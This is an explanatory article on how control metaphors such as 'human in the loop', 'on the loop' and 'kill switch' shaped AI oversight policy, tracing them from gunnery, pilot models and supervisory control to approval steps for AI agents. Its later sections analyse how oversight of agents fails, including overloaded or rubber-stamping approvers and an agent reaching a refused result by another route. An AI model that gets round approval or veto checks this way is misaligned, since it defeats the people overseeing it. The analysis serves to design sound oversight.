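# How control metaphors have shaped AI oversight policy and engineering expectations

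## How technical metaphors can shape rules and designs

Control metaphors in AI policy describe human authority over AI systems in words borrowed from older machines and procedures. Lawmakers and engineers write about humans "in the loop" or "on the loop", kill switches, off buttons and steering. Each phrase once referred to something specific, such as a button that cuts the power to a lathe or a helmsman correcting a ship's course. An AI system may share only some features with the machine, procedure or trade that a phrase came from, and people who know the original can easily assume that the system shares the others too.

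An example from outside technology is police work, where officers commonly describe an investigation as a hunt. *Metaphors We Think With* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011) retells a case from the criminal justice scholar George Kelling, in which a serial rapist attacked 11 girls over 15 months. The police had information that could have prevented some of the attacks if they had shared it with the community, but they kept it secret to set traps. In Kelling's analysis, the officers were so absorbed in the role of hunters that they neglected their duty to protect potential victims.

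### Feedback loops, automation and oversight

The "loop" in "human in the loop" is a feedback loop, and the usual simple example is a thermostat. Suppose someone sets a room thermostat to 20 °C. A sensor measures the air temperature, and the thermostat subtracts that reading from the setting to get the error. When the error rises above 0.5 °C, a switch starts the boiler, and when it falls below −0.5 °C, the switch stops it. This is a loop because the boiler's heat changes the room temperature, which the sensor then measures for the next comparison.

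Delay is usually what makes feedback control go wrong. If a boiler warms a room by 0.1 °C a minute and the sensor, inside a plastic case, lags ten minutes behind the air, the air will already be at 21.5 °C when the sensor registers 20.5 °C and the boiler stops. The room overshoots by 1 °C even though no part is faulty. With the same lag, a more powerful boiler that warms the room by 0.5 °C a minute would overshoot by 5 °C.

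A feedback loop works only if its sensor measures what matters, there is a known correct value to compare the measurement with, its action is strong enough to change the outcome, and the whole loop runs faster than the problem grows. A person can read the gauge, judge whether the reading is acceptable, or turn the valve. Engineers who modelled aircraft pilots treated the pilot as another component with a measurable delay. Saying that a human is "in the loop" doesn't specify which of these jobs the human does, or whether the process can tolerate the time a human takes.

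Automation, autonomy and oversight are also easy to confuse. Automation means that a machine carries out a task that a person would otherwise do. Autonomy is the extent to which a system selects its own actions without asking anyone, including in circumstances its designers did not spell out. Oversight is done by people, and in law it covers duties to let them understand, monitor, correct or halt a system. A thermostat is fully automated but has almost no autonomy. An AI agent, meaning an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks using software tools or machines, can have a good deal of both, and its owner may watch it closely or hardly at all.

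The loop phrases classify systems by a person's role in them. A system with a human in the loop cannot complete an action without a person's input. A system with a human on the loop acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. A system with a human out of the loop acts by itself, and no person can intervene while it acts.

STOA (2021), the European Parliament's science and technology foresight service, pointed out that the term "AI" describes how well a system appears to perform, but not what it does or how. It can therefore refer to almost anything, "from thermostats to 'terminators'". A control arrangement that suits one system called AI may be useless for another.

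### How a metaphor carries inferences

The standard modern account of metaphor comes from *Metaphors We Live By* (1980), by the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson. They treated metaphor as a habit of thought in which people understand one domain, usually an abstract one, through another they know better. People who talk about an argument as a war, for example, speak of attacking positions, defending claims, and winning or losing. This vocabulary implies, for instance, that the other speaker is an opponent and that conceding a point is a defeat. Someone who thinks of an argument as a joint search for an answer has no reason to draw either conclusion. According to *Does the COVID-19 war metaphor influence reasoning?*, the strong form of the theory holds that such metaphors determine how people think and act.

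The same thing can happen with "kill switch". On a machine, a kill switch is a single device in a known place that works at once and, ideally, leaves the machine harmless. People who hear the phrase applied to an AI system may assume all of this is true of the system too, even if no one has said so.

Donald Schön, who worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applied a similar idea to design and social policy. *Generative metaphor* (Schön, 1993), first published in 1979, uses that name for metaphors that produce a new way of seeing a problem. In his engineering example, product researchers could not get a paintbrush with synthetic bristles to lay paint evenly until one of them remarked that a paintbrush is a kind of pump. The comparison was useful even though it is not literally true. It led them to look at the spaces between the bristles, through which a painter forces the paint,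 and they noticed that natural bristles bend in a gradual curve while the synthetic ones bent sharply, which gave them something to fix.

Schön's policy example is slum housing. UIA's *Generative metaphor and policy-making* relates that officials who see a slum as a blight or a disease turn to matching medical remedies, including surgery, which for a neighbourhood means demolition. Officials who see it as a natural community would look for ways to support what is there. Schön concluded that the hard part of social policy has "more to do with problem setting than with problem solving". By the time experts compare remedies, the description of the problem has already excluded some of them. A framing, in this sense, is a way of describing a problem that emphasises some features and leaves others out.

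Some organisations now deliberately write such metaphors for AI. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) lists seven that its researchers tested on members of the US public. In the "amplifier" metaphor, AI turns up the volume of biases already in the data. In the "rigged game" metaphor, the favouritism comes from the people who wrote the rules. A third compares AI to a router saw cutting a groove through wood, where a small error at the start takes the cut further and further off course, so developers must correct it "early and often". All seven describe the same pattern-finding software, but they differ in where they place the blame and what remedies they suggest.

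### Do metaphors change policy preferences?

Lakoff, Johnson and Schön argued mostly from examples. Thibodeau and Boroditsky made the best-known attempt to measure the effect in a 2011 paper. They gave 485 students a paragraph about rising crime in a fictional city, Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and half that it was a virus infecting the city, with identical crime statistics in both versions. The students then wrote what Addison should do. Two coders, who did not know which version each student had read, sorted the answers into enforcement (more police, longer sentences) and social reform (education, jobs, root causes). Of those who read about a beast, 74% proposed enforcement, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus. Only 3% named the metaphor as an influence, while most pointed to the statistics.

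Four online experiments followed. When only one word differed between the reports, the figures were 71% for "beast" and 54% for "virus". The gap vanished when participants supplied a synonym for one of the words and then read a report without the metaphor, so the word alone did not produce the effect. In another test, participants said what they would investigate before giving advice, and 40% of beast readers chose the police or prisons, against 22% of virus readers. That gap also vanished when the metaphor came in the last sentence. Thibodeau and Boroditsky inferred that people use a metaphor to organise what they read after it. They also reported that the metaphor moved answers by 18 to 22 percentage points, while Republicans differed from other participants by only 8 or 9. *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, a later set of experiments, found the effect even among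 people who could not remember which metaphor they had read.

In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, the Dutch team of Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) looked for the same effect and did not find it. The original design had no neutral version, so they added one that simply called crime "a problem". They also wrote versions without the paragraph's other figurative phrases, such as the city's weakened "defense systems", and in two of their four experiments they recorded people's preferences before the reading as well as after. Neither metaphor made a difference in any of the four, including the largest, with 1,026 participants, which they had sized to detect a small effect. In the two experiments with before-and-after measurements, reading about crime moved people towards enforcement whatever the wording.

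The dispute depended on how to classify one answer on the list, neighbourhood watch programmes, which both teams had counted as enforcement. In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) asked a new group to rate the policies from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement). Neighbourhood watch had scored 59 in their 2011 ratings and now scored 37. When they counted it as reform, the Dutch team's largest experiment showed a gap of 4.9 points in the predicted direction, and their own new experiment showed a gap of 5.1.

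The new count deserves some caution because the direction of the result depends on how one ambiguous answer is classified. Under the old count, the combined data ran opposite to the prediction, with virus readers favouring enforcement. A cleaner test in the same paper offered 521 people only two policies, street patrols or education reform. Patrols were chosen by 61.0% of beast readers and 53.4% of virus readers, a gap of under eight points. Republicans and Democrats differed by 22 points in that test, so the earlier finding that a metaphor outweighs party loyalty did not hold up.

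*A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* found the beast and virus effect again, and a review of framing research by Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) judged linguistic framing powerful but its effects "not inevitable". The research suggests that one metaphor can move lay readers by a few points on a question where they have no firm view, but often has no effect. Political examples don't settle whether metaphors shape policy or follow from it. Thibodeau and Boroditsky mention Ronald Reagan's "war on drugs", after which US incarceration more than quadrupled, but a president who already wants longer sentences has good reason to call the policy a war.

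Experiments on AI wording are fewer, and so far they suggest that wording matters less than content. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had US participants read seven or eight pages about either large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) or recommendation systems. One version described the software in human terms, such as how models "think", and the other described the same facts in terms of mechanisms. All 815 participants in the analysis had passed a reading comprehension test on the text.

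Across both technologies, results on 12 of 13 measures favoured the hypothesis that human-like wording made no difference. One of the 12 covered fear of losing control, including whether people might become unable to turn advanced systems off, but the data on that measure were inconclusive for the language-model texts alone. A separate group that read articles warning of catastrophe from AI came to see AI's effect on society more negatively and lost confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues do not rule out that human-like wording has a small effect, or one that builds up over years.

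Two other experiments did change opinion, using frames that carried their own message. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, people who read a "social progress" frame supported AI more than people who read a "Pandora's box" frame. Because "Pandora's box" is both a metaphor and a warning, this comparison cannot separate the effect of the metaphor from the effect of the warning. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) found that good news about AI and the environment lowered support for regulation among 2,142 Americans.

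None of these experiments varied a control metaphor. They also tested members of the public in a single sitting, whereas a legislative drafter may work with a phrase for months and then define it, and an engineer may turn it into a specification. The metaphor's influence could be weaker in these settings, because experts know what they mean, or stronger, because a phrase in a statute binds people who never chose it. The experiments make it plausible that a control metaphor misled somebody, but showing that it did in a given case requires documents.

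### Analogies in AI policy

The broadest collection of such phrases for AI is the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a 2023 survey by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas. It lists 55 analogies and sorts them by what they emphasise about AI, such as what it is, how it works or what people use it for. Maas argues that analogies matter at five stages: when people develop a technology, when academics study its effects, when regulators set their agenda, when policymakers settle the terms of debate, and when legislatures and courts respond. He supports this with cases from internet policy where the choice of analogy materially affected the outcome.

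The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* picks out some of Maas's contrasts. AI can be a "critical strategic asset" or a "generally enabling technology", "our creation" or an "agent". Governments guard strategic assets and spread enabling technologies, so the choice of label affects which policy seems appropriate. Maas does not think any of these terms is strictly right or wrong, and he asks policymakers to choose metaphors knowingly rather than give them up.

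The politicians who make rules for AI describe it differently from the people they govern. *UK Compass*, a consultancy's report on a December 2025 survey of British adults, found that politicians describe AI in terms of journeys, races and war, while the public describes it in terms of brains, machines, monsters and fakes. The journey, the most common metaphor among politicians, made up only 2.3% of the public's descriptions. A minister who promises to steer AI may therefore be using a metaphor that few listeners share.

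Those examples mostly describe the thing to be governed. "In the loop", "kill switch" and "off button" describe methods of governing it, so they are easier to check: someone can test whether a method works under stated conditions.

### Testing a control metaphor

Four questions apply to any such framing:

1. What was the source practice?
2. What conditions made it work there?
3. Do those conditions hold for the AI system in question?
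4. Did a document or a decision rely on a condition that does not hold?

Kelling's case shows how these metaphors work. Police looking for a rapist withheld information from the public, much as hunters keep quiet so that an animal won't be warned and escape. A rapist might well flee a public warning, so this reason for silence still applied. But the decision also relied on the police being free to wait. Hunters can wait because doing so usually harms nobody else, whereas this man went on attacking girls.

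The word "hunt" may not have caused that decision. Detectives have other reasons for secrecy, such as protecting evidence, and Kelling's explanation is an interpretation of their conduct. It is among the weakest kinds of evidence that a metaphor misled someone.

The strongest evidence that a metaphor shaped a rule or design is testimony, an accident report or a design memo showing that a particular person misread the metaphor, believed the system had something it lacked, and acted on that belief. Such records are rare because people seldom write down assumptions they haven't noticed making.

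Anyone can compare a rule with the machine it governs and find conditions that the machine does not meet, without knowing what the drafters had in mind. For example, a regulation might give a supervisor a veto over a process that finishes before any person could react. The comparison shows that the rule will not work as written, but not whether the metaphor is to blame, because the drafters may have seen the gap and accepted it to reach agreement.

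A critic's complaint is even weaker evidence, because the critic argues that a phrase misleads without identifying anyone it misled or any provision that depends on it. The critic may be right, but critics of human-like language about AI also had a reasonable argument, and Hou and colleagues found little or no immediate effect when they tested it.

A loose phrase can also be harmless. Journalists may call a proposal a "kill switch bill" even though its text never uses that phrase and defines the required shutdown in detail. Companies that have to comply will work from that definition.

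## "In the loop": from pilot models to approval steps

"In the loop" started as a description of people working as parts of a weapon. An aircraft in the Second World War could fly a kilometre while a shell was in the air, so anti-aircraft crews had to aim ahead of it. *Datum for its Own Annihilation* (Mindell, 1996), a history of control engineering from 1916 to 1945, describes how some crew members followed the aircraft through telescopes and measured its range. A computer called a gun director used their readings to predict where the aircraft would be. The guns then turned there under power, or crew members turned them to match a pointer.

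To make this chain accurate, engineers needed to know how its human parts behaved. In England, the electrical engineer Arnold Tustin tested the "layers" who aimed a power-driven gun. *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior* (McRuer and Krendel, 1974) reports that he hoped to find a roughly linear response, in which twice the aiming error produced twice the movement. Engineers could then have analyzed the layer with the theory they already used for servomechanisms, the feedback-controlled motors that move heavy equipment to a set position.

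In a May 1941 memo, *The Human Being as a Fundamental Link in Automatic Control Systems*, Harold Hazen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suggested that designers study the operator "as an integral component of an automatic control system". The memo appeared in the journal *Design Issues* in 2013. The government committee Hazen worked for funded seven studies of people tracking targets and measuring range. It also looked for standards for choosing range-finder operators, based on criteria including eyesight, coordination and the distance between their pupils. Norbert Wiener, who studied the prediction of aircraft paths for the same committee, later extended the concept of feedback to animals as well as machines and named the field cybernetics, after the Greek for steersman.

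After the war, Birmingham and Taylor of the US Naval Research Laboratory turned the idea of the human component into a design rule. In *A Design Philosophy for Man-Machine Control Systems* (1954), they argued that people respond more precisely and consistently when their task is simple. They concluded that engineers should design the machine so that its operator need act "only as a simple amplifier", pushing the control further when the error is larger and doing no calculation.

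For *Human Where?* (2022), Anderson and Fort searched old technical reports for the phrase "human in the loop." The earliest printed use they found is in a 1958 report from the same laboratory, though they think engineers were probably saying something similar by the mid-1940s. They also found early authors who had a person monitor the equipment for safety, so the idea of a human overseer is not purely modern. Birmingham and Taylor, however, kept that job separate from the human in the loop, whom they saw as a component to replace with a machine wherever feasible.

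### The crossover model

McRuer and Krendel describe experiments in which an operator watched a screen that showed only the gap between a simulated vehicle's position and its target position. The target moved unpredictably, and the operator used a small, stiff stick to keep the gap close to zero.

The operator's behavior depended on the vehicle. When the stick set the rate of turn, as a steering wheel does in a car, a professional instructor pilot moved it in proportion to the gap, with a delay of 0.14 seconds. When the stick set acceleration, as on a spacecraft without damping, the same pilot had to respond to how fast the gap was changing, and the delay grew to 0.43 seconds. With a vehicle that veered off by itself, the delay shrank to 0.07 seconds.

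This means there is no single equation for a pilot. But pilots adjust to each vehicle in such a way that pilot and vehicle together behave nearly the same every time. The crossover model describes the combination:

pilot × vehicle ≈ ωc · e^(−jωτ) / (jω)

Here ω is the frequency of a wobble in radians per second, τ is the delay in seconds, and j is the square root of −1, which engineers use to keep track of timing. The crossover frequency, ωc, reflects how strongly the pilot corrects. The loop suppresses wobbles much slower than ωc and has little effect on much faster ones. The model is most reliable around ωc, the range that matters most for stability.

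Two parts of the formula make the correction late. Dividing by jω means that the vehicle builds up its response over time, which puts it a quarter of a cycle, or 90°, behind. The term e^(−jωτ) is the delay, which adds a further lag of ωτ radians. If the total reaches half a cycle, or 180°, at the crossover frequency, each correction arrives when the error has already reversed, and it pushes the vehicle further off. The phase margin is the distance from that point:

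phase margin = 90° − ωcτ (after converting ωcτ from radians to degrees)

Suppose a pilot has a crossover frequency of 4 radians per second and a delay of 0.3 seconds. Multiplying them gives a phase lag of 1.2 radians, or about 69°, which leaves a margin of about 21°. An extra delay of less than 0.1 seconds would use up that margin, as would correcting about a third more strongly with the same delay.

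A crossover frequency of 4 means that for every degree the aircraft's nose is off target, the pilot brings it back at 4° per second. But the pilot is responding to the error of 0.3 seconds ago. If the nose starts 1° to the left, it will swing 0.7° to the right before the pilot's corrections catch up, then a little under 0.5° to the left, and so on until it settles. With a delay of 0.45 seconds, the first swing would be 1.3°, the next nearly 1.6°, and they would keep growing, whereas the nose would have stayed 1° off if nobody had touched the stick.

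Aviation engineers call this a pilot-induced oscillation. McRuer (1995) reviewed famous cases for NASA and found that many kinds of interaction between pilot and aircraft can produce severe oscillations. In the simplest kind, according to the National Academies' *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997), the pilot starts by correcting errors as usual and may then move the controls in time with the oscillation once it has fully developed. A pilot can often escape by easing off the controls, but that is hard when the task requires tight control, such as just before touchdown.

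Early aircraft needed a pilot to keep them stable, so a person in the loop could prevent a crash as well as cause one. Engineers had to work out whether the pilot would stabilize or destabilize each aircraft in each task, using the pilot's delay and gain (how strongly the pilot responds to a given error).

### Simulators, missiles and training data

By the 1960s, space engineers had the opposite problem from the gunnery researchers. They had built missiles to fly without people and now wanted to let astronauts take part. Smith (1967) wrote the "Man in the Loop" volume of *Analysis and Design of Space Vehicle Flight Control Systems* for NASA. He recommended first modeling the pilot with an equation, then replacing the equation with a trained person in a simulated cockpit. Test pilots would fly each phase many times and rate the controls from 1 (excellent) to 10 (catastrophic), and the engineers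 would change the design until it scored 3 or better.

In this work, a man in the loop meant that a real person flew the simulation. The person still steered continuously, but the purpose was to test a design. Anderson and Fort found that "human in the loop" was used for this kind of simulation by 1988. Smith pointed out that a simulator could not reproduce the psychological effect of real danger, although he thought the results were satisfactory with well-chosen and motivated subjects.

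Remotely guided weapons put a communications link in the loop. The operator of the German Hs 293 glide bomb, first used in 1943, sat in the launching aircraft, watched a flare on the bomb's tail and steered the bomb towards a ship with a joystick. Any lag in such a link adds to the operator's own, and the example above shows how little extra lag may be tolerable. The operator had less to do in later designs. The US Navy's SLAM missile, used in the 1991 Gulf War, sent an infrared picture back to an aircraft, where a crew member picked the aim point. The missile then guided itself to that point. People described both systems as having a man in the loop, although the operator had gone from steering the weapon to making one choice late in its flight.

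In the early 1990s, machine learning researchers took up the phrase to describe people who help train an algorithm. Anderson and Fort's first example is from 1993. In active learning, for instance, a program that sorts photographs selects the ones it classifies with the least confidence, and a person labels them. The program trains on those labels, then selects more photographs. Chatbot developers use a related method in which people choose the better of two answers to the same question. A second model learns to predict those choices, and the developers train the chatbot to produce answers that this model scores highly.

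These are real feedback loops, because the person's judgement changes the system's later output, which people then judge again. But the person corrects the model rather than its individual outputs in use. A labeller may finish work months before a hospital or a bank installs the software, and won't be there when it makes a mistake. A late label can leave a model out of date, but it doesn't cause the kind of oscillation that a pilot's late movement of the stick does.

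"Human in the loop" now covers people in very different positions. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, contrast an annotator who labels training examples with a manager who can, in theory, override a hiring recommendation. Computer scientists describe both as humans in the loop. A company could truthfully say that its hiring software had humans in the loop, meaning the annotators, while an applicant took it to mean that somebody had read the application.

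### Approving an agent's actions

With AI agents, the phrase usually means a person approves an action before the agent takes it. Suppose someone asks a coding agent to free up space on a server. The agent looks through the files, decides one folder contains old backups, and proposes a command to delete it. The software shows the command and waits. The command runs if the person approves it. Otherwise, the agent has to try something else or stop.

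Baum and Laux call this arrangement a gate, and they think only a gate should be called "human in the loop." They describe a person who has only a veto as "on the loop," which is closer to what engineers call supervisory control.

The approver's job has little in common with the instructor pilot's. The pilot makes a stream of corrections, each with a size and a direction, and sees the effect of one while making the next, whereas the approver gives a single yes or no. If the approver refuses to let the agent delete the backup folder, the agent still has no indication of which folder it should have chosen unless the approver also writes an explanation.

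In the experiments, the pilot's screen also showed the error, because the equipment had the vehicle's intended position. The approver's screen doesn't show how far the proposed command is from the right one, so the approver has to work out the right action and compare the command with it. That may take as much knowledge as doing the task.

The phrase also came to serve as an assurance. McRuer and Krendel would have asked how long the human's delay was before saying whether the loop would be stable. *What is Human-in-the-Loop?*, a short explainer from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, includes the benefit in its explanation of the term, presenting the approach as "ensuring that complex or high-stakes tasks benefit from human judgment and oversight". *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) adds that people also find the phrase reassuring because somebody will bear the consequences if a system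 does harm, and so has an incentive to prevent mistakes. It also observes that the phrase suggests the problem of regulation is solved once experts are in the loop.

Tustin's gun layers and the operators Birmingham and Taylor treated as simple amplifiers were in the loop, but halting the system was not part of their role. Some people now assume that the term always implied this power. The trade magazine Gear Technology, for example, describes "in the loop" as originally an engineering term that required a human who could halt the system. This is wrong about the earlier engineering practice, but the mistake appears harmless, since there is no sign that a factory or designer relied on it.

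### What an approval step needs

Whether a person in the loop makes a system safer depends on conditions that aircraft designers worked hard to meet. Smith thought that a pilot in command of an automatic system needed adequate information and an adequate way to interrupt it. The pilot also had to be monitoring the system already, because someone who takes over a control loop may need 15 to 30 seconds to adapt, which can be too long in an emergency.

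Information is often the hardest of these to provide to someone overseeing an agent. A pilot has instruments that measure the aircraft directly, but an approver often depends on the agent's own account of what it is doing and why. An agent that has mistaken a folder of live data for old backups will probably describe it as old backups. Baum and Laux distinguish between a person who could have reached the same judgement by independent means and one whose judgement depends on the system's picture of the situation. An approver who reads only the agent's summary is in the second position and is therefore poorly placed to catch errors in it.

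Smith notes that the early experimenters limited their subjects to a small, highly trained and highly motivated group, and the pilot equations describe people like that. The person approving an agent's command may be an experienced systems administrator, or may be using an agent because they don't know how to write the command.

The time condition changes more than the others. An aircraft keeps moving while its pilot thinks, but an agent that has asked for permission waits. An approver who takes ten minutes instead of ten seconds cannot cause the kind of oscillation found in the crossover model, provided nothing important changes in the meantime. Time runs short again when there are many requests. An agent that asks for approval 200 times in an hour leaves the approver 18 seconds for each, even if the approver does nothing else.

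An approver also needs the power to change the outcome. At a minimum, the software must block the action until the approver answers, and must not let the agent get the same result another way after a refusal. Organisations can take this power away without changing the software, for example by setting an approval quota that leaves employees no time to investigate and refuse.

Finally, there has to be one identifiable loop for the person to be in. The pilot in the experiments had one stick and one error to correct. Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car that asks for confirmation before changing lanes, reroutes around traffic unless somebody overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than any person could respond. Whether a human is in the loop depends on which of these functions is meant.

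Agents make this harder because one approval can cover many steps. A person who lets an agent run a script has approved everything in it, perhaps including steps the agent has just written and nobody has read. The blog post *because i say so thats why* argues that there is always a human in the loop, since somebody eventually has to decide whether an agent's work has succeeded. That may be true of the job as a whole, but a person who only checks the final result has no say in earlier steps, such as a deletion.

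### The case for approval steps

Still, it isn't wrong to call an approver a human in the loop. Words often outlast the equipment they came from, and people who "dial" a number on a touchscreen aren't confused about how the phone works. Approval steps also have older precedents outside control engineering. Businesses have long required a second signature on large payments, and people don't judge that practice by comparing the second signatory to a gun layer.

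An approval step handles a person's absence better than piloting does. An unstable aircraft crashes if its pilot stops responding, but the backup folder stays where it is while an approver is away. For actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting data or sending money, inaction is usually the safer default. An approval step can also record who agreed to what, which helps make somebody answerable in the way *Society-in-the-Loop* describes. A designer can reserve the step for the few actions where a mistake would do serious harm, which gives the approver more time for each request.

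These merits depend on the person being willing and able to refuse. Baum and Laux argue that someone who has to click "approve" every time, but does so without real judgement, is in the loop without overseeing anything. Finding out how often this happens would take experiments and accident records. In their view, a person who isn't needed for each decision but is well prepared to step in may provide better protection.

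Baum and Laux also see a conflict when the person whose approval keeps the work moving is also the overseer. That person is part of the process and may want the task finished as much as the agent's developers do. Most people who use a coding agent on their own project are in this position. Where a separate overseer for each action is impractical, Baum and Laux suggest having someone independent review the pattern of decisions afterwards. They also suggest designing the system to flag when the approver's judgement disagrees with an independent benchmark.

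## "On the loop": the human as supervisor with a veto

Long before military planners wrote of humans "on the loop", engineers had worked out the role of an overseer who steps in only when needed. They called it supervisory control and developed it to deal with communication delays. Someone on Earth operating a robot arm on the Moon would see each movement at least 2.6 seconds after commanding it, a far longer delay than a pilot's control loop can tolerate. In experiments in the 1960s, people working with similar delays learned to move the arm a little, stop, wait for the picture to catch up and move again, which was safe but very slow. William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) suggested giving the arm sensors and a computer so that it could correct its own errors on the spot. The person would set goals, watch the results and take over if something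 went wrong.

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, applied the idea to the remote vehicles that were starting to take over dangerous work from divers. An experimental arm from the same MIT laboratory worked this way. To take a nut off a bolt, the operator placed the gripper on the nut and pressed buttons to record a short program. The arm gripped the nut, gave it half a turn and pulled. If the resistance exceeded a set level, the nut was still on the bolt, so the arm went back and turned it again. The operator could take over by pulling on the control stick, or halt everything with a stop button.

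These conditions are close to ideal for a veto. The operator had written the program and knew what should happen next. There was only one arm to watch, and if it stopped halfway, the nut stayed where it was.

### Ten levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank's report is now best known for a list of ten ways to divide a decision between a person and a computer. In paraphrase:

1. The person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out.
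2. The computer helps by working out the options.
3. The computer works out the options and suggests one.
4. The computer chooses an action, and the person may or may not take it.
5. The computer chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer chooses an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it.
7. The computer does the whole job, then tells the person what it did.
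8. The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if asked.
9. The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if it decides the person should know.
10. The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell the person.

Level 5 is the approval step that people now call "in the loop". "On the loop" usually means level 6, but people also use it for level 7, where the person learns of an action afterwards and can only prevent the next one. An earlier version of the list gave the person at level 6 "plenty of time" to stop an action. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, changed this to a "restricted time" to veto it.

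They mainly wanted to correct a weakness in the scale, which gives one number to a system that may do several jobs. They separated gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, so that each could have its own level. They also warned that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", so a designer who moves a system up the scale also creates new tasks for people.

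A single number is not enough to describe a weapon's autonomy. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, compared a Samsung sentry gun, which finds targets by itself but doesn't fire by itself, with precision-guided munitions, which move and detonate by themselves but don't choose their targets. It is hard to say which is more autonomous. In 2012 the Defense Science Board advised the Pentagon to stop using levels of autonomy, partly because they drew designers' attention to the computer and away from how it worked with its operators.

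### The Air Force's loop

Section 4.6 of the U.S. Air Force's *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) discusses humans on the loop, but the loop there is a different one, the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide and act). John Boyd, a fighter pilot and strategist, used this cycle to explain how one side in a fight gains the advantage. A pilot who completes the cycle before the opponent does leaves the opponent reacting to a situation that no longer exists.

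The planners expected that by 2047 technology would cut each cycle of the loop to microseconds or nanoseconds. The loop would then move towards a "perceive and act" vector, with the steps in between mostly gone. More and more, people would be "on the loop" instead of "in the loop", which meant watching while the system carried out some of the decisions. The planners added that people would keep the ability to override the system instantaneously.

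A reader who took "override" to mean a veto over each decision would have expected more than human reaction time allows. A person takes perhaps a quarter of a second to react to an expected signal, and a system with a one-microsecond cycle would complete 250,000 cycles in that time. Someone could still call off the mission or change what the aircraft was allowed to do next, and the planners may have meant only that by the word. They wanted commanders to set the level of autonomy by type and phase of mission, much as they set rules of engagement for troops, and they left it to political and military leaders to decide whether machines should make lethal decisions at all.

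An override also has to reach the aircraft. The U.S. Air Force acknowledged that there is "never a 100 percent guarantee" that a message will arrive, because a fault or an enemy could block it.

The change of loop matters because the two loops require different things of the person. In McRuer and Krendel's pilot experiments, the loop had a target and a measured error, and a slow human response could make it unstable. Boyd's loop is a contest in which a slow response lets the enemy act first, and it has no measured error for a supervisor to watch. Planners who think in terms of Boyd's loop therefore have a strong reason to take people out of the loop and little guidance on what a person on the loop should monitor.

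Air Force colonel Brandon Baker used "the loop" in another sense when he described plans for small drones in 2016. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that he wanted to take the pilot "out of the loop" of flying one aircraft and put the pilot "on the loop", in charge of a fleet. A human would still make the decisions about airstrikes, so the same pilot would be on the loop for flying and in the loop for strikes.

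### From weapons to cars and agents

Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity* in November 2012, two days before the Pentagon issued its directive on autonomous weapons. The report sorted robotic weapons by whether a human was in, on or out of the loop when the weapon selected targets and used force. The international relations blog Duck of Minerva said the report had "significantly honed" the campaign against killer robots, because earlier critics had confused autonomous weapons with remotely piloted drones.

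The classification came with a qualification that later users often dropped. Human Rights Watch counted a weapon as fully autonomous if a human was on the loop but had such limited supervision that the weapon was effectively out of the loop. By that standard, an override button alone isn't enough to put someone on the loop.

The European Commission's expert group on AI used a similar trio of terms in its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) but defined them differently. A human in the loop can intervene in every decision cycle, which the group thought was often neither possible nor desirable. A human on the loop can intervene during the system's design and monitor its operation. "Human-in-command", which replaced "out of the loop", means that a human can oversee the system's overall activity and decide when and how to use it. The group's definition of "on the loop" doesn't require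 a veto over an action in progress. An engineer could satisfy it with a design review and a dashboard, while a reader who knew the phrase from the weapons debate would expect an override.

Principles into Practice's *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, a guide for people developing AI for the UK military, adds "over", "beside" and "after" the loop, but also explains why more prepositions don't help much. When a pilot fires an AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile in service since 1991, the pilot picks out a hostile aircraft on radar and launches. The missile flies to a set area, finds the aircraft with its own radar and calculates how to hit it. Whether the pilot is in the loop depends on whether the loop includes the decision to launch or only the final guidance. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) avoids this problem in its opening definition of autonomous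 weapons as systems that "select and engage targets based on sensor processing rather than human inputs".

The engineering body SAE International grades driving automation from 0 to 5. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road the whole time. At level 3, the driver may look away but must take over when the car signals. At level 4, the car needs no help within set limits, such as a mapped district, and at level 5 it can drive anywhere a person could. "On the loop" describes a level 2 driver reasonably well but fits a level 3 driver poorly, because that driver must be ready to respond without having to watch.

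The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, doubts that the public can easily follow these levels. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), it also said that product names such as Autopilot and ProPilot can add to the confusion about how much a car can do.

People who run AI agents now use "on the loop" in roughly the 2012 sense. A programmer tired of approving every command can let a coding agent work without asking. The agent's commands scroll past in a window, and the programmer can press a key to interrupt it. The same programmer can also run ten agents at once.

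### What a veto needs

A veto protects people only if the supervisor notices that something is wrong, understands it well enough to choose a better course, and has time to act. The command to stop must also reach the system and leave things no worse than before.

The time condition is the easiest to calculate. Suppose that each system under supervision produces one decision every 10 minutes that needs a person's judgement, and that each takes the supervisor 45 seconds. The supervisor's load is the share of available time that these decisions take up:

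load = number of systems × 45 seconds ÷ 600 seconds

With 20 systems, the load is 150% of the supervisor's capacity. Every 10 minutes, 20 decisions arrive and the supervisor can deal with about 13, so after an hour about 40 are waiting and a new one will wait half an hour. More skill or concentration would reduce this backlog only if it made the supervisor faster.

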